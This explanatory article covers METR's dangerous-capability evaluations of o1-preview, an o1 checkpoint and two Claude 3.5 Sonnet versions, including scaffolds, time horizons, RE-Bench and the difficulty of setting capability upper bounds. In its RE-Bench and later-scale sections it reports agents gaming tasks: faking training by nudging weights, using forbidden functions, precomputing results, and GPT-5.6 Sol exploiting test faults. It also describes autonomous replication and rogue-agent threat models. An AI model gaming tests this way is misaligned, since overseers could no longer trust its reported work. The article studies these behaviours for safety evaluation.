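# METR's evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and OpenAI o1-preview

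## Which models METR tested, when and on what terms

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California, that studies how much the most advanced AI systems can do on a computer without human help. Between September 2024 and January 2025, it published results on four language models. Two were OpenAI's o1-preview and an unreleased version of its successor, o1. The other two came from Anthropic, which had named both Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

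METR gave the models practical tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and compared their results with those of skilled people on the same tasks. METR concluded that o1-preview, the first of the four models, did not exceed the best public model METR had tested, but added that it could not confidently set an upper limit on what o1-preview might be able to do.

### Why METR tests whether models can act alone

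Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started METR in 2022 as ARC Evals, a division of the Alignment Research Center. It became independent and took its current name in December 2023. METR expects that AI systems will at some point be able to do most of what people can do. Its central worry is that humanity could lose control of systems that are more capable than people and pursue goals that conflict with human interests. METR wants evidence of this danger early because there might be too little time to respond once it is obvious.

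The ability to work alone is worth measuring because, as Barnes (2024) argued in the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, a model that cannot keep pursuing a goal for a day is badly handicapped as a threat of almost any kind. Barnes felt fairly relaxed about models that could do less than a person does in a day, and thought the same probably held up to weeks. How reliable a model must be depends on the danger. A rogue agent that has to gather resources and withstand human attempts to stop it is likely to fail if it makes many mistakes, while a company that uses models to speed up its own AI research can tolerate a good many, because its staff can arrange the work so that little is lost when an attempt fails.

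METR left it to others to test whether models could help design biological weapons or persuade people of falsehoods, partly because it expected its work to be more useful elsewhere and partly because it lacked the expertise. Barnes also put little weight on whether a model could operate a screen and mouse, the headline feature of the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because she thought a model capable enough to be dangerous could do nearly everything by typing commands.

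### How a test runs

Suppose a small business wants to merge two customer spreadsheets into one list with no duplicates. An **agent** does the whole job without human help, whereas a chatbot gives advice or code to paste in. The model writes a command that opens the first file, a program runs the command and returns the output, and the model writes the next command, until the list is finished. The program around the model is the **scaffold**. It supplies the instructions and tools, and in some versions it collects several possible next steps from the model and selects one to carry out.

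Now suppose the agent hands in an empty list. The evaluators read the record of the run and find that the model wrote its commands in a format the scaffold could not process. They change the format, run the task again and get a correct list from the same model. **Elicitation** means changing a model's prompts, tools, scaffold or training to get it to show its full ability. Some faults are obvious from the record. Barnes mentioned models that refuse a task on ethical grounds, and models that submit an answer very early without checking it.

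METR interprets the agent's score by comparing it with a **human baseline**, the recorded time or score of a skilled person who attempts the same task in a similar environment. If an experienced analyst needs forty minutes to merge the two lists, the evaluators know roughly how large a task the agent has completed.

An **upper bound** is a level of ability that the evaluators can be confident the model does not exceed. It is much harder to establish than a lower bound. A single success proves that the agent can merge two lists, but if the model fails in one scaffold, the evaluators still have to rule out that it would have succeeded with a better prompt, a better tool or a little more training.

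### The order of events

METR had tested models from both companies before, but not regularly. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024), a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, METR examined GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 and then seemed to have no special access. The dated list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has a matching gap between a March 2023 report on GPT-4 and Claude and a 7 August 2024 report on GPT-4o. METR tested the four models discussed here during the busier period that followed.

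| Model | Public release | METR's access | METR's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | From 3 September 2024 (an early version from 26 August); testing ended 9 September | 12 September 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) | 20 June 2024 | First look by June 2024 | 30 October 2024 |
| o1 checkpoint | None | Probably between October and early December 2024 | Summary 5 December 2024; report 31 January 2025 |
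| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 22 October 2024 | Before release | 31 January 2025 |

The dates are most exact for o1-preview. OpenAI (2024) gave them in its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its testing. METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini (a faster relative, good at coding) on 28 August, and o1-preview itself on 3 September. It stopped testing on 9 September, and the system card and METR's report are both dated 12 September. That gave METR two weeks with the model family and six days with o1-preview itself. By comparison, METR's *Autonomy evals guide* describes an elicitation procedure that METR hoped a small, experienced team could complete within a month.

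Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) on 20 June. METR had examined it at least briefly by then. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), a forum post from that June, quotes Anthropic on METR's "initial exploration" of abilities relevant to autonomy. METR's full report on the old model came out on 30 October, eight days after Anthropic had released the newer model under the same name, so readers that week could easily have mistaken it for a report on the new one.

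OpenAI wrote in the o1 system card of 5 December 2024 that METR had tested "an earlier checkpoint of o1", meaning a copy of the model saved at some point during its development. METR's figures are therefore not results for the released o1, for o1-pro (the variant that runs with more computing power) or for the older o1-preview. OpenAI gave no dates for METR's tests, but they presumably took place between October and early December, when its outside testers had access to versions of o1.

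One of OpenAI's own tests on o1-preview suggests that such differences between versions can matter. OpenAI gave the model twelve attempts at each of a set of hacking puzzles written for high-school competitions. A near-final version solved 26.7% of them, and the final version solved 43.0%. The figures for puzzles written for professionals were 2.5% and 7.3%. These were not METR's tasks, so the size of the gap can't be assumed to apply to them, and the results don't show whether the released o1 would have scored higher or lower than METR's checkpoint. They are still enough reason to treat the checkpoint and the released model separately.

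On 31 January 2025, METR published a single report on the o1 checkpoint and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Until then, the public had only OpenAI's short summary of the o1 tests. In those tests, the checkpoint performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task, when used with a scaffold adapted to it.

### Two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic presented the October model as an upgrade and kept the name. Software developers could tell the releases apart because the model names they used in code ended in a date, 20240620 or 20241022. Everyone else needed their own way to distinguish them, and Zvi Mowshowitz settled on "3.5.1". His *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5* (2024) records the irritation this caused and a reply from Sam McAllister of Anthropic, who granted that the name was imperfect but did not want to add "another confusing decimal". On stage, Barnes showed a chart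 that included both models and asked Anthropic to fix its naming.

METR adopted the labels "(Old)" and "(New)" for the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (METR, 2025) uses both labels, alongside plain "o1", for models it compares with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Other documents can be less clear. When OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best existing public model, it must have meant the old version, because the new one had not yet been released. OpenAI used the same unmarked name in the text of its o1 system card in December, when it could have meant either version.

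### Whether METR tested the new Sonnet before its release

In the *Model Card Addendum* that accompanied the new Sonnet, Anthropic did not say when METR tested the model. It described the tests by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, two government bodies, as "joint pre-deployment testing", but wrote only that it had collaborated with METR on "an independent assessment". The institutes also called their work a pre-deployment evaluation in the technical report they published in November 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

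METR tested the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Mowshowitz's post on the release quotes METR as having carried out "an independent pre-deployment assessment of the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet model", with a report to follow soon. This is consistent with Barnes's talk in October 2024, at most nine days after the model's public release, which already included preliminary scores for the model. The charts compared it with human experts over many hours of work.

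METR tested the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, but it is less clear how much of the testing it had finished by 22 October. The report expected "soon" came out 101 days later, in January, and METR could have kept running tasks in the meantime. Anthropic may therefore not have had every score in the report when it decided to release the model.

### The terms of access

Barnes said that an evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement and receives some access to the model, but "you do not have any authority over warning people" if something looks wrong. If METR did see a worrying result, Barnes expected it would mostly run more tests to find out whether the model was broadly capable or only good at that set of tasks. It could also alert people with a legal right to know. Barnes said government agencies increasingly had some power to act on such a warning, while METR had very little.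 Barnes was describing METR's dealings with the companies in general and did not go through the contract for any one model.

METR had already tried to correct the impression that it was monitoring the industry. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role* (2024), it asked people not to regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described that earlier work as informal pilots or research collaborations, in which it had no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies and nobody formally expected the findings to affect release decisions. Barnes returned to the point in October, saying that METR was short of talented staff, that the companies were not always cooperative, and that nobody else should relax on the assumption that "METR's got it covered".

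The results eventually became public despite the confidentiality agreements. OpenAI included METR's findings in both of its system cards, even the unwelcome one that METR could not say how capable the models might be, and METR published its own reports on all four models. According to Barnes, however, the agreements left METR without the freedom to raise an alarm independently. That freedom would matter most before a release, when a warning could still make a difference.

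Donations fund METR, which says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. The companies do give it free use of their models, which it needs for evaluations and other research. METR therefore still depends on them, though less than it would if they paid it a fee, and a company that disliked a report could decline to provide its next model.

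METR also received little information about the models it was given access to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had not known which tool-calling formats the o1 checkpoint had learned, or other relevant facts about its training. Without such information, an evaluator has to work out by trial and error how to make the scaffold and the model work together.

The terms have since improved on this point, but others are much the same. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a setup guide for OpenAI's own scaffold, the model's unedited reasoning, and a second version of the model described as "railfree". It still signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and that only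 the researchers on an evaluation may see what the model writes.

None of this arises when METR tests a model without its developer's involvement. DeepSeek had published the weights (the numbers that make up the model) of DeepSeek-V3, so METR could run its tests in early 2025 on a copy hosted by a third company, with no link to DeepSeek. But METR can do this only once a model is public.

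## The general autonomy tasks and how scores became human time

### What the tasks asked for

METR tested all four models on its **general autonomy tasks**, a suite of 77 practical problems. They cover cyberattacks, AI research, ordinary software engineering, and what METR calls autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself to new machines, obtains the resources to keep running, and adjusts to obstacles. Each task gives the agent written instructions and a command line, and a program scores the agent's submission. METR chose problems that no model could solve in a single reply.

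The tasks fall into 30 families, each with its own setup and scoring method. A web-hacking family, for instance, might include one task about tricking a site's database into running an attacker's commands and another about planting a script in a page that other visitors will load. The shortest tasks take a skilled person about five minutes and the longest take several hours, though few take more than four hours. METR kept most of the families private to keep the answers out of models' training data.

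*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of tasks of such lengths from METR's later suites. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person 9 minutes. Writing a script to convert data between two formats, working only from examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, with the goal of making it 30 times faster, takes 8 hours.

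These times come from experts METR hired to attempt the tasks. Most of them first had to pass a moderately hard test in software engineering, AI research or cybersecurity, and then worked only on tasks from that field. They had the same resources as the agent, plus a web browser to fill gaps in their knowledge, but could not use language models. By February 2025, when METR reported on DeepSeek-V3, the suite had 76 of these tasks (METR had dropped one with a scoring fault) and the seven machine-learning tasks of RE-Bench. For all but 12 tasks, at least one hired expert had succeeded. Those 12 required knowledge that none of the experts had, so METR took times for three of them from rougher quality checks and estimated times for the other nine by studying the tasks.

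METR made every task easier than the real activity it was worried about. A criminal who wants to make money from hacking has to find a victim, get in, avoid detection and collect the money, whereas an agent in METR's suite only has to break into a deliberately vulnerable practice site. An agent that succeeds may still be useless to the criminal, but one that fails after a fair chance probably could not manage the harder job either. Failure is therefore more informative than success, provided that it reflects the model's abilities and not a fault in the scaffold. The suite also contains some harmless tasks, which test the general ability to work alone.

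### Turning scores into minutes

Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) completed about 40% of the tasks. That number means little by itself, since METR could have raised or lowered it by adding easy or hard tasks. To make it meaningful, METR first estimated how much time people would need to do equally well. People limited to five minutes per task would complete very few, while people given eight hours would complete nearly all. They reach 40% at about 35 minutes per task, so METR matched Sonnet (Old) to people with that time limit.

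This matches totals only. The agent may have failed at some ten-minute tasks and succeeded at some that took people two hours.

In its February 2025 report, METR used a second method, based on how an agent's success changes with task length. METR ran almost every model at least five times on each task and counted a score of 0.8 or more as a success. It then fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to estimate the probability of success at each task length. METR divided each task's weight by the square root of its family's size so that large families would not dominate the result. Nine tasks from one family therefore count as much as three unrelated ones.

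The curve is easiest to understand through log-odds. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Even odds give a log-odds of zero. Take an invented agent whose results fit this line:

log-odds of success = 5 − log₂(minutes a person needs)

Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds of success by one. At 32 minutes, log₂(32) is 5, so the log-odds are zero and the agent succeeds half the time. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of about 1.39. The log₂ of the task's length in minutes is then 3.61, so the task is about 12 minutes long. The agent has a 2% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

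The curve therefore predicts that the invented agent will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human 32 minutes. This length is its **50% time horizon**. Its 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a little over a third as long. Real agents' success rates fall more gradually as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. None of the models compared in the February report, which included o1 and Sonnet (New), had an 80% horizon above 20 minutes.

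A horizon of 32 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The agent's chance of success also varies among half-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. For example, GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

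### Why the two methods can disagree

Suppose the invented agent faces ten tasks. Two take people 16 minutes each and eight take 64 minutes. The agent has a 73% chance at each short task and a 27% chance at each long one, so on average it completes 3.6 of the ten. People who must stop before 64 minutes complete only the two short tasks, while those with the full 64 minutes complete all ten. The first method therefore matches the agent to people with about 64 minutes, twice its 50% horizon.

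If the mix is reversed to eight short tasks and two long ones, the agent completes 6.4 on average. People can complete eight in 16 minutes, so the first method now gives 16 minutes for the same agent.

The logistic curve is meant to avoid this dependence on the mix of task lengths. It does so perfectly in the invented example but only partly with real tasks, where METR has to choose which tasks to include at each length, what score counts as a success and what shape of curve to fit. According to a research note from METR (2026), the uncertainty from the choice of tasks alone is often a factor of two in either direction. The two methods happened to agree quite well for Sonnet (Old). The February report placed it level with DeepSeek-V3, whose 50% horizon was about half an hour, close to the earlier figure of 35 minutes.

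### What the models scored

In METR's first tests, o1-preview used a basic scaffold and scored below GPT-4o, OpenAI's older general-purpose model. METR then spent four days adapting the scaffold, and o1-preview's performance rose to about the level of Sonnet (Old).

The o1 checkpoint did slightly worse than Sonnet (New) in the basic scaffold and considerably better in a tailored one.

| Model | Basic scaffold | Tailored scaffold |
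|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Below GPT-4o | About level with Sonnet (Old), or people with 35 minutes per task |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Level with people who had about 1 hour per task | No result reported |
| o1 checkpoint | Slightly below Sonnet (New) | Level with people who had about 2 hours per task |

The tailored scaffold divided the work among an advisor, an actor and a rater, and the same model can play all three roles. METR's DeepSeek-V3 report fully describes such a loop. The numbers below are for that version, and METR may have set up the o1 version differently.

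An agent might, for example, have to merge two customer lists. As advisor, the model reads the record so far and writes one plan, perhaps to check whether both files use the same column names. As actor, it proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, so the agent can depart from a bad plan. As rater, it scores each of the six commands twice, on a scale from −2 to 2. A command that prints the first lines of both files might get a 2 and a 1, for an average of 1.5, while one that deletes duplicates before the agent has looked at the data might average −1. The scaffold runs the command with the highest average, adds the output to the record and starts again with a new plan, until the agent submits its answer or runs out of time or tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). DeepSeek-V3 had limits of ten hours and 2 million tokens.

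Unlike a simple scaffold, the loop lets the model reject a bad command before running it. This matters in a long task, where one careless deletion can ruin an hour of work. The drawback is that the model has to write a plan, six commands and a set of ratings to take a single step. The loop was still well worth using for DeepSeek-V3. METR's basic scaffold had worked for most leading models but could not get proper results from this one, and switching to the loop improved its performance significantly.

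### Whether the comparison between o1 and Claude was fair

Some of o1's lead over Sonnet (New) in the table came from METR's engineering, because METR adapted the scaffold to o1 and left Claude with the basic one. When both models used the basic scaffold, Claude was slightly ahead. These results don't show how much Claude would have gained from a scaffold adapted to it, so they don't establish that o1 was twice as capable.

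Using the basic scaffold for both would not have settled the matter either, because a scaffold can suit one model better than another. The o1 checkpoint may have lost points because METR did not know its tool-calling formats. METR (2026) later found evidence of such differences when it moved its tests to new software in January 2026 and ran five models on the same tasks in both setups. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9 minutes to 6, and the horizon of o3, o1's successor, fell from 94 minutes to 78. These two models had significantly lower task scores in the new setup, and the other three showed no significant change.

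A fairer comparison would have given each model equal scaffold work and an equal token budget. METR did not do this in later work either. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that most models in METR's time-horizon data ran in one standard scaffold, which METR modified slightly for o1 and o1-preview.

The imbalance mattered less for METR's purposes. METR wanted to know whether either model could be dangerous, and each model's best result is the most relevant to that question. The two-hour figure is good evidence of what o1 could do, and the one-hour figure of what Claude could do without much help, but comparing them is a weak way to rank the two models.

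### Few human attempts and tidy tasks

Both conversions depend on the human times, and METR had few of them. In the February report, it acknowledged that completion times varied widely between people, that it had only a few attempts per task, and that it had not told the experts how to balance speed against accuracy. Its time-horizon work still has this problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports about four human attempts per task in METR's newer suite of 228 tasks, and 29% of the tasks use values from experts instead of measured times.

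METR responds that such errors affect all models in much the same way. If it underestimates how hard a task is, every model that completes the task gets too little credit. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend across models more than the horizon of any one model. In an independent reanalysis that supports this view, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the human times in several ways and found that the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 35 minutes could become anything from 15 to 80. METR also averages human times from successful attempts only, and accounting for failed ones raised horizons by 28–47%.

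Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem, which affects the range of task lengths where the 2024 models scored. Their analysis allows the difficulty of a task for AI to rise unevenly with its length. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of the older suite, we can infer little about two models' relative abilities from a gap below half an hour, and rather more from a gap between half an hour and two hours.

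The other main objection is that the tasks are artificial. METR agreed that automatic scoring had restricted what it could test, and that some tasks, such as building a web server, were cleaner and more self-contained than the real job. To try to measure how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues later rated tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. They found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but were improving at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks.

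METR also compared how long different people took to make real repairs to its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. An "hour" of human time in METR's results is therefore best read as an hour for a capable newcomer, since someone who knows the project might need only a few minutes.

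In late 2026, AI is still weak at tasks that no program can score. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes a new METR task in which models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged the results and found none good enough to use.

### The same models on the later scale

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues applied the logistic method to a broader set of 170 tasks, including 66 that take a person 30 seconds or less. The 2024 models had shorter 50% horizons than before. Sonnet (Old) and o1-preview were at about 20 minutes, Sonnet (New) fell from one hour to just under half an hour, and o1 fell from two hours to about 40 minutes. Different tasks and a different conversion are enough to explain drops of this size, so the lower figures are not evidence that the models had got worse. The order of the models stayed much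 the same.

METR has since had trouble measuring the longest horizons. Its 2025 suite and the enlarged version of January 2026 contain few very long tasks, and METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable. Cheating makes measurement harder still. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often exploited faults in the tests. Its horizon was about 11 hours with those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

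Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the newest results, from an update with longer tasks, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal, who cites the news site The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks leading models can handle is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

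## The AI research tasks and the comparison with human experts

Most of METR's general autonomy tasks, such as breaking into a practice site, end in either success or failure, but progress in AI research is usually a matter of degree. An engineer who has made a training program twice as fast can often make it faster still, so the useful measure is how much the engineer improves it in a given time. METR built **RE-Bench** to test models on this kind of work, and used it to judge whether they could speed up the development of AI itself. It consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, each of which should take an expert about eight hours.

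### A language model without division

In each problem, the agent has to improve a number, such as a program's running time or a prediction's accuracy. Barnes gave two examples in *METR Updates & Research Directions*. One was to speed up a calculation by writing a custom kernel, which is low-level code for a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used to train AI models. The other was to build a masked language model without division or exponentiation.

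A masked language model learns to fill in missing words. Given "She paid the cheque into the" and then a blank, it should predict "bank". The standard kind of network scores how relevant each of the other words is, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a word = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all the words

If only two words mattered, "paid" with a score of 1 and "cheque" with a score of 2, their weights would be 0.27 and 0.73. The formula needs both forbidden operations. An agent could instead set negative scores to zero and use the positive ones directly as weights, but these weights wouldn't add up to 1, which can make training unstable. So the agent has to try an idea, train the network, measure how well it predicts the hidden words, and revise. METR added artificial restrictions like this one so that an agent could not do well by reproducing a standard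 tutorial from memory.

Every task comes with working but mediocre code, and submitting it unchanged earns a score of 0. A score of 1 corresponds to a reference solution that an expert spent much longer than eight hours writing. The agent can run a command during the task to see its current score.

### How the experts did

METR recruited 61 people with professional machine-learning experience from its staff's contacts, applicants for its research jobs, and graduate students. It matched them to tasks in their field and collected 71 eight-hour attempts. The average final score was 0.64.

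METR asked the human experts to get a good score within two hours and the best score they could within eight. It later acknowledged that having two goals may have lowered their scores at both points, since someone who needs a quick result may choose an approach that allows little further progress in the later hours.

No expert's attempt lasted longer than eight hours. To estimate what a person could do in 16 hours, METR took the better score from two experts who worked separately, and for 32 hours it took the best score from four. The 16-hour estimate may well be too low, because one person working for 16 hours could build on what they did in the first eight.

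### The results for the four models

According to OpenAI, METR found that o1-preview made "non-trivial progress" on two of the seven tasks, somewhat below the best public model. That model, Sonnet (Old), made such progress on three tasks by METR's count.

OpenAI had also given o1-preview 97 multiple-choice questions based on its interviews for research engineers. The model got 76.8% right, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4o. OpenAI cautioned that its interview questions represent about an hour's work, while real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year. RE-Bench tasks fall between the two in length, and on them o1-preview could rarely turn its knowledge into working improvements.

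METR's later reports on two DeepSeek models help show how Sonnet (New) and the o1 checkpoint compared with human experts. With eight hours per task, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile. It needed 16 hours to match what o1 did in one. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) put R1 at the 28th percentile with 16 hours per task, "much lower" than Sonnet (New) and o1, which implies that both were well above the 28th percentile when given the same time.

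METR also reused the tasks in its time-horizon work, where it had to classify each run as a success or failure. Kwa and colleagues counted a run as a success if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a web page built from METR's published run logs, gives each model's success rate, presumably under the same rule.

| Model | Result in METR's reports | Successful runs in the later logs |
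|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Progress on 2 of 7 tasks | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) | Progress on 3 of 7 tasks | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Well above the 28th percentile with 16 hours | 9% |
| o1 | Well above the 28th percentile with 16 hours | 7% |

The last column makes the models look worse than the middle column does because it counts a run as zero even if the run gets most of the way to the human average. It is also too noisy to rank the top three models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a later model with a longer time horizon than any of them, succeeded in only 3% of its runs.

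### Why the time budget decides who looks better

Barnes showed the audience two charts of the AI research tasks, one to make them feel as safe as possible and one to scare them.

One reassuring chart compared Sonnet (Old) with some of the better human experts. The experts started slowly but reached much higher scores, and they seemed likely to keep improving with more time. The agent's scores levelled off, and extra hours and GPU time barely improved them.

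For the chart, METR gave Sonnet (New) 16 separate 30-minute attempts, each with 30 minutes of GPU time, and kept the highest score. This method, called **best-of-k**, splits a time budget into k attempts, in this case replacing a single eight-hour attempt. The score rose a lot, and most of the rise came from splitting the time. The old and new Sonnets performed similarly when each made a single long attempt, but the new one gained more from best-of-k.

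Barnes guessed that one long attempt works so badly because mistakes stay in the record of past steps, which the model reads before each new step. After a mistake, the model continues from a slightly confused starting point and may begin to repeat itself or go off course, while a fresh attempt starts with a clean record. She also suspected that o1-preview tried to do most things in one step and was poor at running an experiment and changing its plan in response.

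Kwa and colleagues later read 32 of o1's failed runs across METR's wider set of tasks. In half of them the agent gave up early, often submitting an answer it had not checked, so another six hours would not have helped. The agent kept repeating an action that didn't work in only two of the runs, though this was the most common failure for an older GPT-4 model.

Under best-of-k scoring, a hypothetical agent that finds a good solution in 10% of its half-hour attempts would have about a 19% chance of finding one in two attempts, 57% in eight and 81% in 16. The figure for 16 attempts follows from the chance that they all miss, which is 0.9^16, or about 0.19.

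Suppose an agent finds a good solution, which scores 0.9, in 10% of its attempts and scores 0.2 in the rest. A single attempt averages 0.27. The best of 16 averages 0.77, which is above the experts' 0.64, although the agent is no better at the task. If the agent finds the solution in only 1% of attempts, it has a 15% chance of finding it at least once in 16, and if it never finds the solution, repetition doesn't help.

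When METR plotted o1-preview's results this way, the line no longer levelled off but kept rising. However, the extra attempts on that chart used extra GPU time, whereas Claude's 16 attempts had shared the eight hours that a single agent would have had.

### Whether the best of sixteen counts as real ability

Barnes was undecided. She had been thinking about it "over the last few days" and could argue either side.

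One argument for counting best-of-k results is that some real work has a clear score and is easy to restart. For example, a company trying to make a kernel faster could run the agent 16 times and use the fastest version. Barnes also expected the gap between one attempt and many to close for such tasks. A developer can train a model to imitate its own best attempts, a method called expert iteration, until it does as well in one attempt as it used to in many. On this view, best-of-k results are an early indication of what the next model will do in a single attempt.

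The counterargument is that most tasks, unlike those in RE-Bench, have no scoring program to pick out the 0.9 solution from 16 attempts. A laboratory with 16 draft research plans could choose one at random, but that would lose the benefit of repeated attempts. On RE-Bench, it would bring the average score back down to 0.27. Mistakes also do more harm outside a test. A failed run in a sealed environment harms nothing, but an agent that helps run a research organisation can spoil other people's work, and nobody can restore the organisation from a saved copy.

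The best-of-16 score is therefore a fair measure of what a company could get out of a model on well-defined engineering problems. The single-attempt score is a much more accurate measure of what a rogue agent could do, because such an agent has little room for error.

### What else distorts the comparison

METR limited the agents by elapsed time, so a model that responded slowly took fewer steps. According to OpenAI's system card, slow access made the comparison between o1-preview and the best public model imprecise. DeepSeek-V3's score also depended partly on the speed of an outside company's servers.

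METR also used different attempt lengths. o1 had two hours per attempt, so it got four attempts in eight hours, while a model with half-hour attempts got 16. This could have helped or hurt o1, depending on how much it gained from the longer run. For the invented agent, four half-hour attempts find the good solution 34% of the time, so a two-hour attempt would have to succeed 34% of the time to be equally useful. The Claude models also used a different scaffold, so these results are as weak a basis for ranking Claude against o1 as the general autonomy scores.

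One task involved a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's performance changes as developers make it larger or train it for longer. METR noticed that agents often did well on this task because they happened to pick good numbers, and that they would not have thought to try others on their own. Best-of-k gave them an unfair advantage because the repeated runs let them try other numbers anyway. METR dropped the task from its DeepSeek evaluations, which left six tasks.

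With so few tasks, one task can change the average considerably. When OpenAI's o3 did worse than other models on RE-Bench in 2025, a commenter in the forum thread *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* advised against giving the result much weight because it came from only five tasks.

METR let the human experts use AI tools on RE-Bench, though not on the general autonomy tasks. Their average score of 0.64 therefore reflects some help from language models. Experts without that help might have scored lower, so a model could fall short of the average and still match an unaided expert. The assisted score is the right standard for judging whether an agent could replace a researcher, because researchers at AI companies have such tools too.

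Some agents also got good scores without doing the work. Barnes described one that had to train a model to match the performance of a reference model. The agent decided that training was unnecessary and altered the weights slightly to simulate its effect, and the result performed as well as the reference. METR had tested its tasks thoroughly with people, but Barnes said models still break tasks in ways people don't, and evaluators have to read the records to find out. METR has also seen models use forbidden functions or make code look faster by storing its results in advance.

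Best-of-k scoring makes such tricks distort the results more. If an agent cheats in one attempt out of ten and the trick earns the top score, a cheating attempt will determine the result in 81% of 16-attempt batches. METR briefly reviewed some of DeepSeek-V3's runs for this reason and noticed no cheating.

### AI research ability in late 2026

Newer models have nearly saturated RE-Bench. In the Stanford AIMS Lab figures, the success rate rises from 9% for Sonnet (New) to 19% for o3, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly every Opus 4.6 run matched the experts' average for a working day. Barnes had expected training to bring single attempts up to the level of best-of-k on tasks with a clear score, and single attempts now succeed almost every time.

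Scores on other tests of the same kind have risen too. On MLE-bench, where agents enter machine-learning competitions, the best result rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). In early 2025, the best agent at replicating published machine-learning papers scored 27%, compared with 41% for people on the same papers.

Agents do less well when the goal is new research that no program can score. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a test in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 started from the same point as two human teams preparing conference papers. Over six days, it completed a substantial amount of engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers. Two papers are a small sample, and conferences reject many human papers too, but the result fits with METR's recent finding that no model could design an evaluation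 good enough for METR to use.

Such limits may not last long. The 2024 version of AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research, needed a person to write a template for every experiment. Its developers had removed that requirement by 2025.

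## Why METR set no upper limit, and how developers and critics responded

METR found no significant evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) or the o1 models were dangerously capable, but it could not establish a robust limit on their capabilities. The one-hour and two-hour results therefore reflect the performance METR achieved with the models in the time it had. Someone with more time or better knowledge of how the developers had trained them might have achieved better performance.

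### Failures that looked fixable

METR's reasons for setting no upper limit are clearest for the o1 checkpoint. A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised the model's performance considerably, so METR had little reason to assume that more work would not raise it further.

Even in the tailored scaffold, METR judged about 70% of the checkpoint's failures to be likely spurious, according to OpenAI's o1 system card. A **spurious failure** is one that METR attributed to something possibly fixable, such as misuse of a tool, rather than to a basic limit of the model. If an agent merging two customer lists identifies every duplicate but can't save the file because it calls the editing tool in the wrong format, the failure is spurious. Failing to realise that "J. Smith" and "John Smith" at one address are probably the same customer would instead be evidence about the model's ability.

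Because METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training, it found these cases harder to tell apart.

The checkpoint had also succeeded at a kind of reasoning task that no public model had managed in METR's tests, which required working out the hidden rules of a complex environment by observing it and running experiments. A model that can do that but makes mistakes with a file editor more likely lacks practice with the editor than intelligence.

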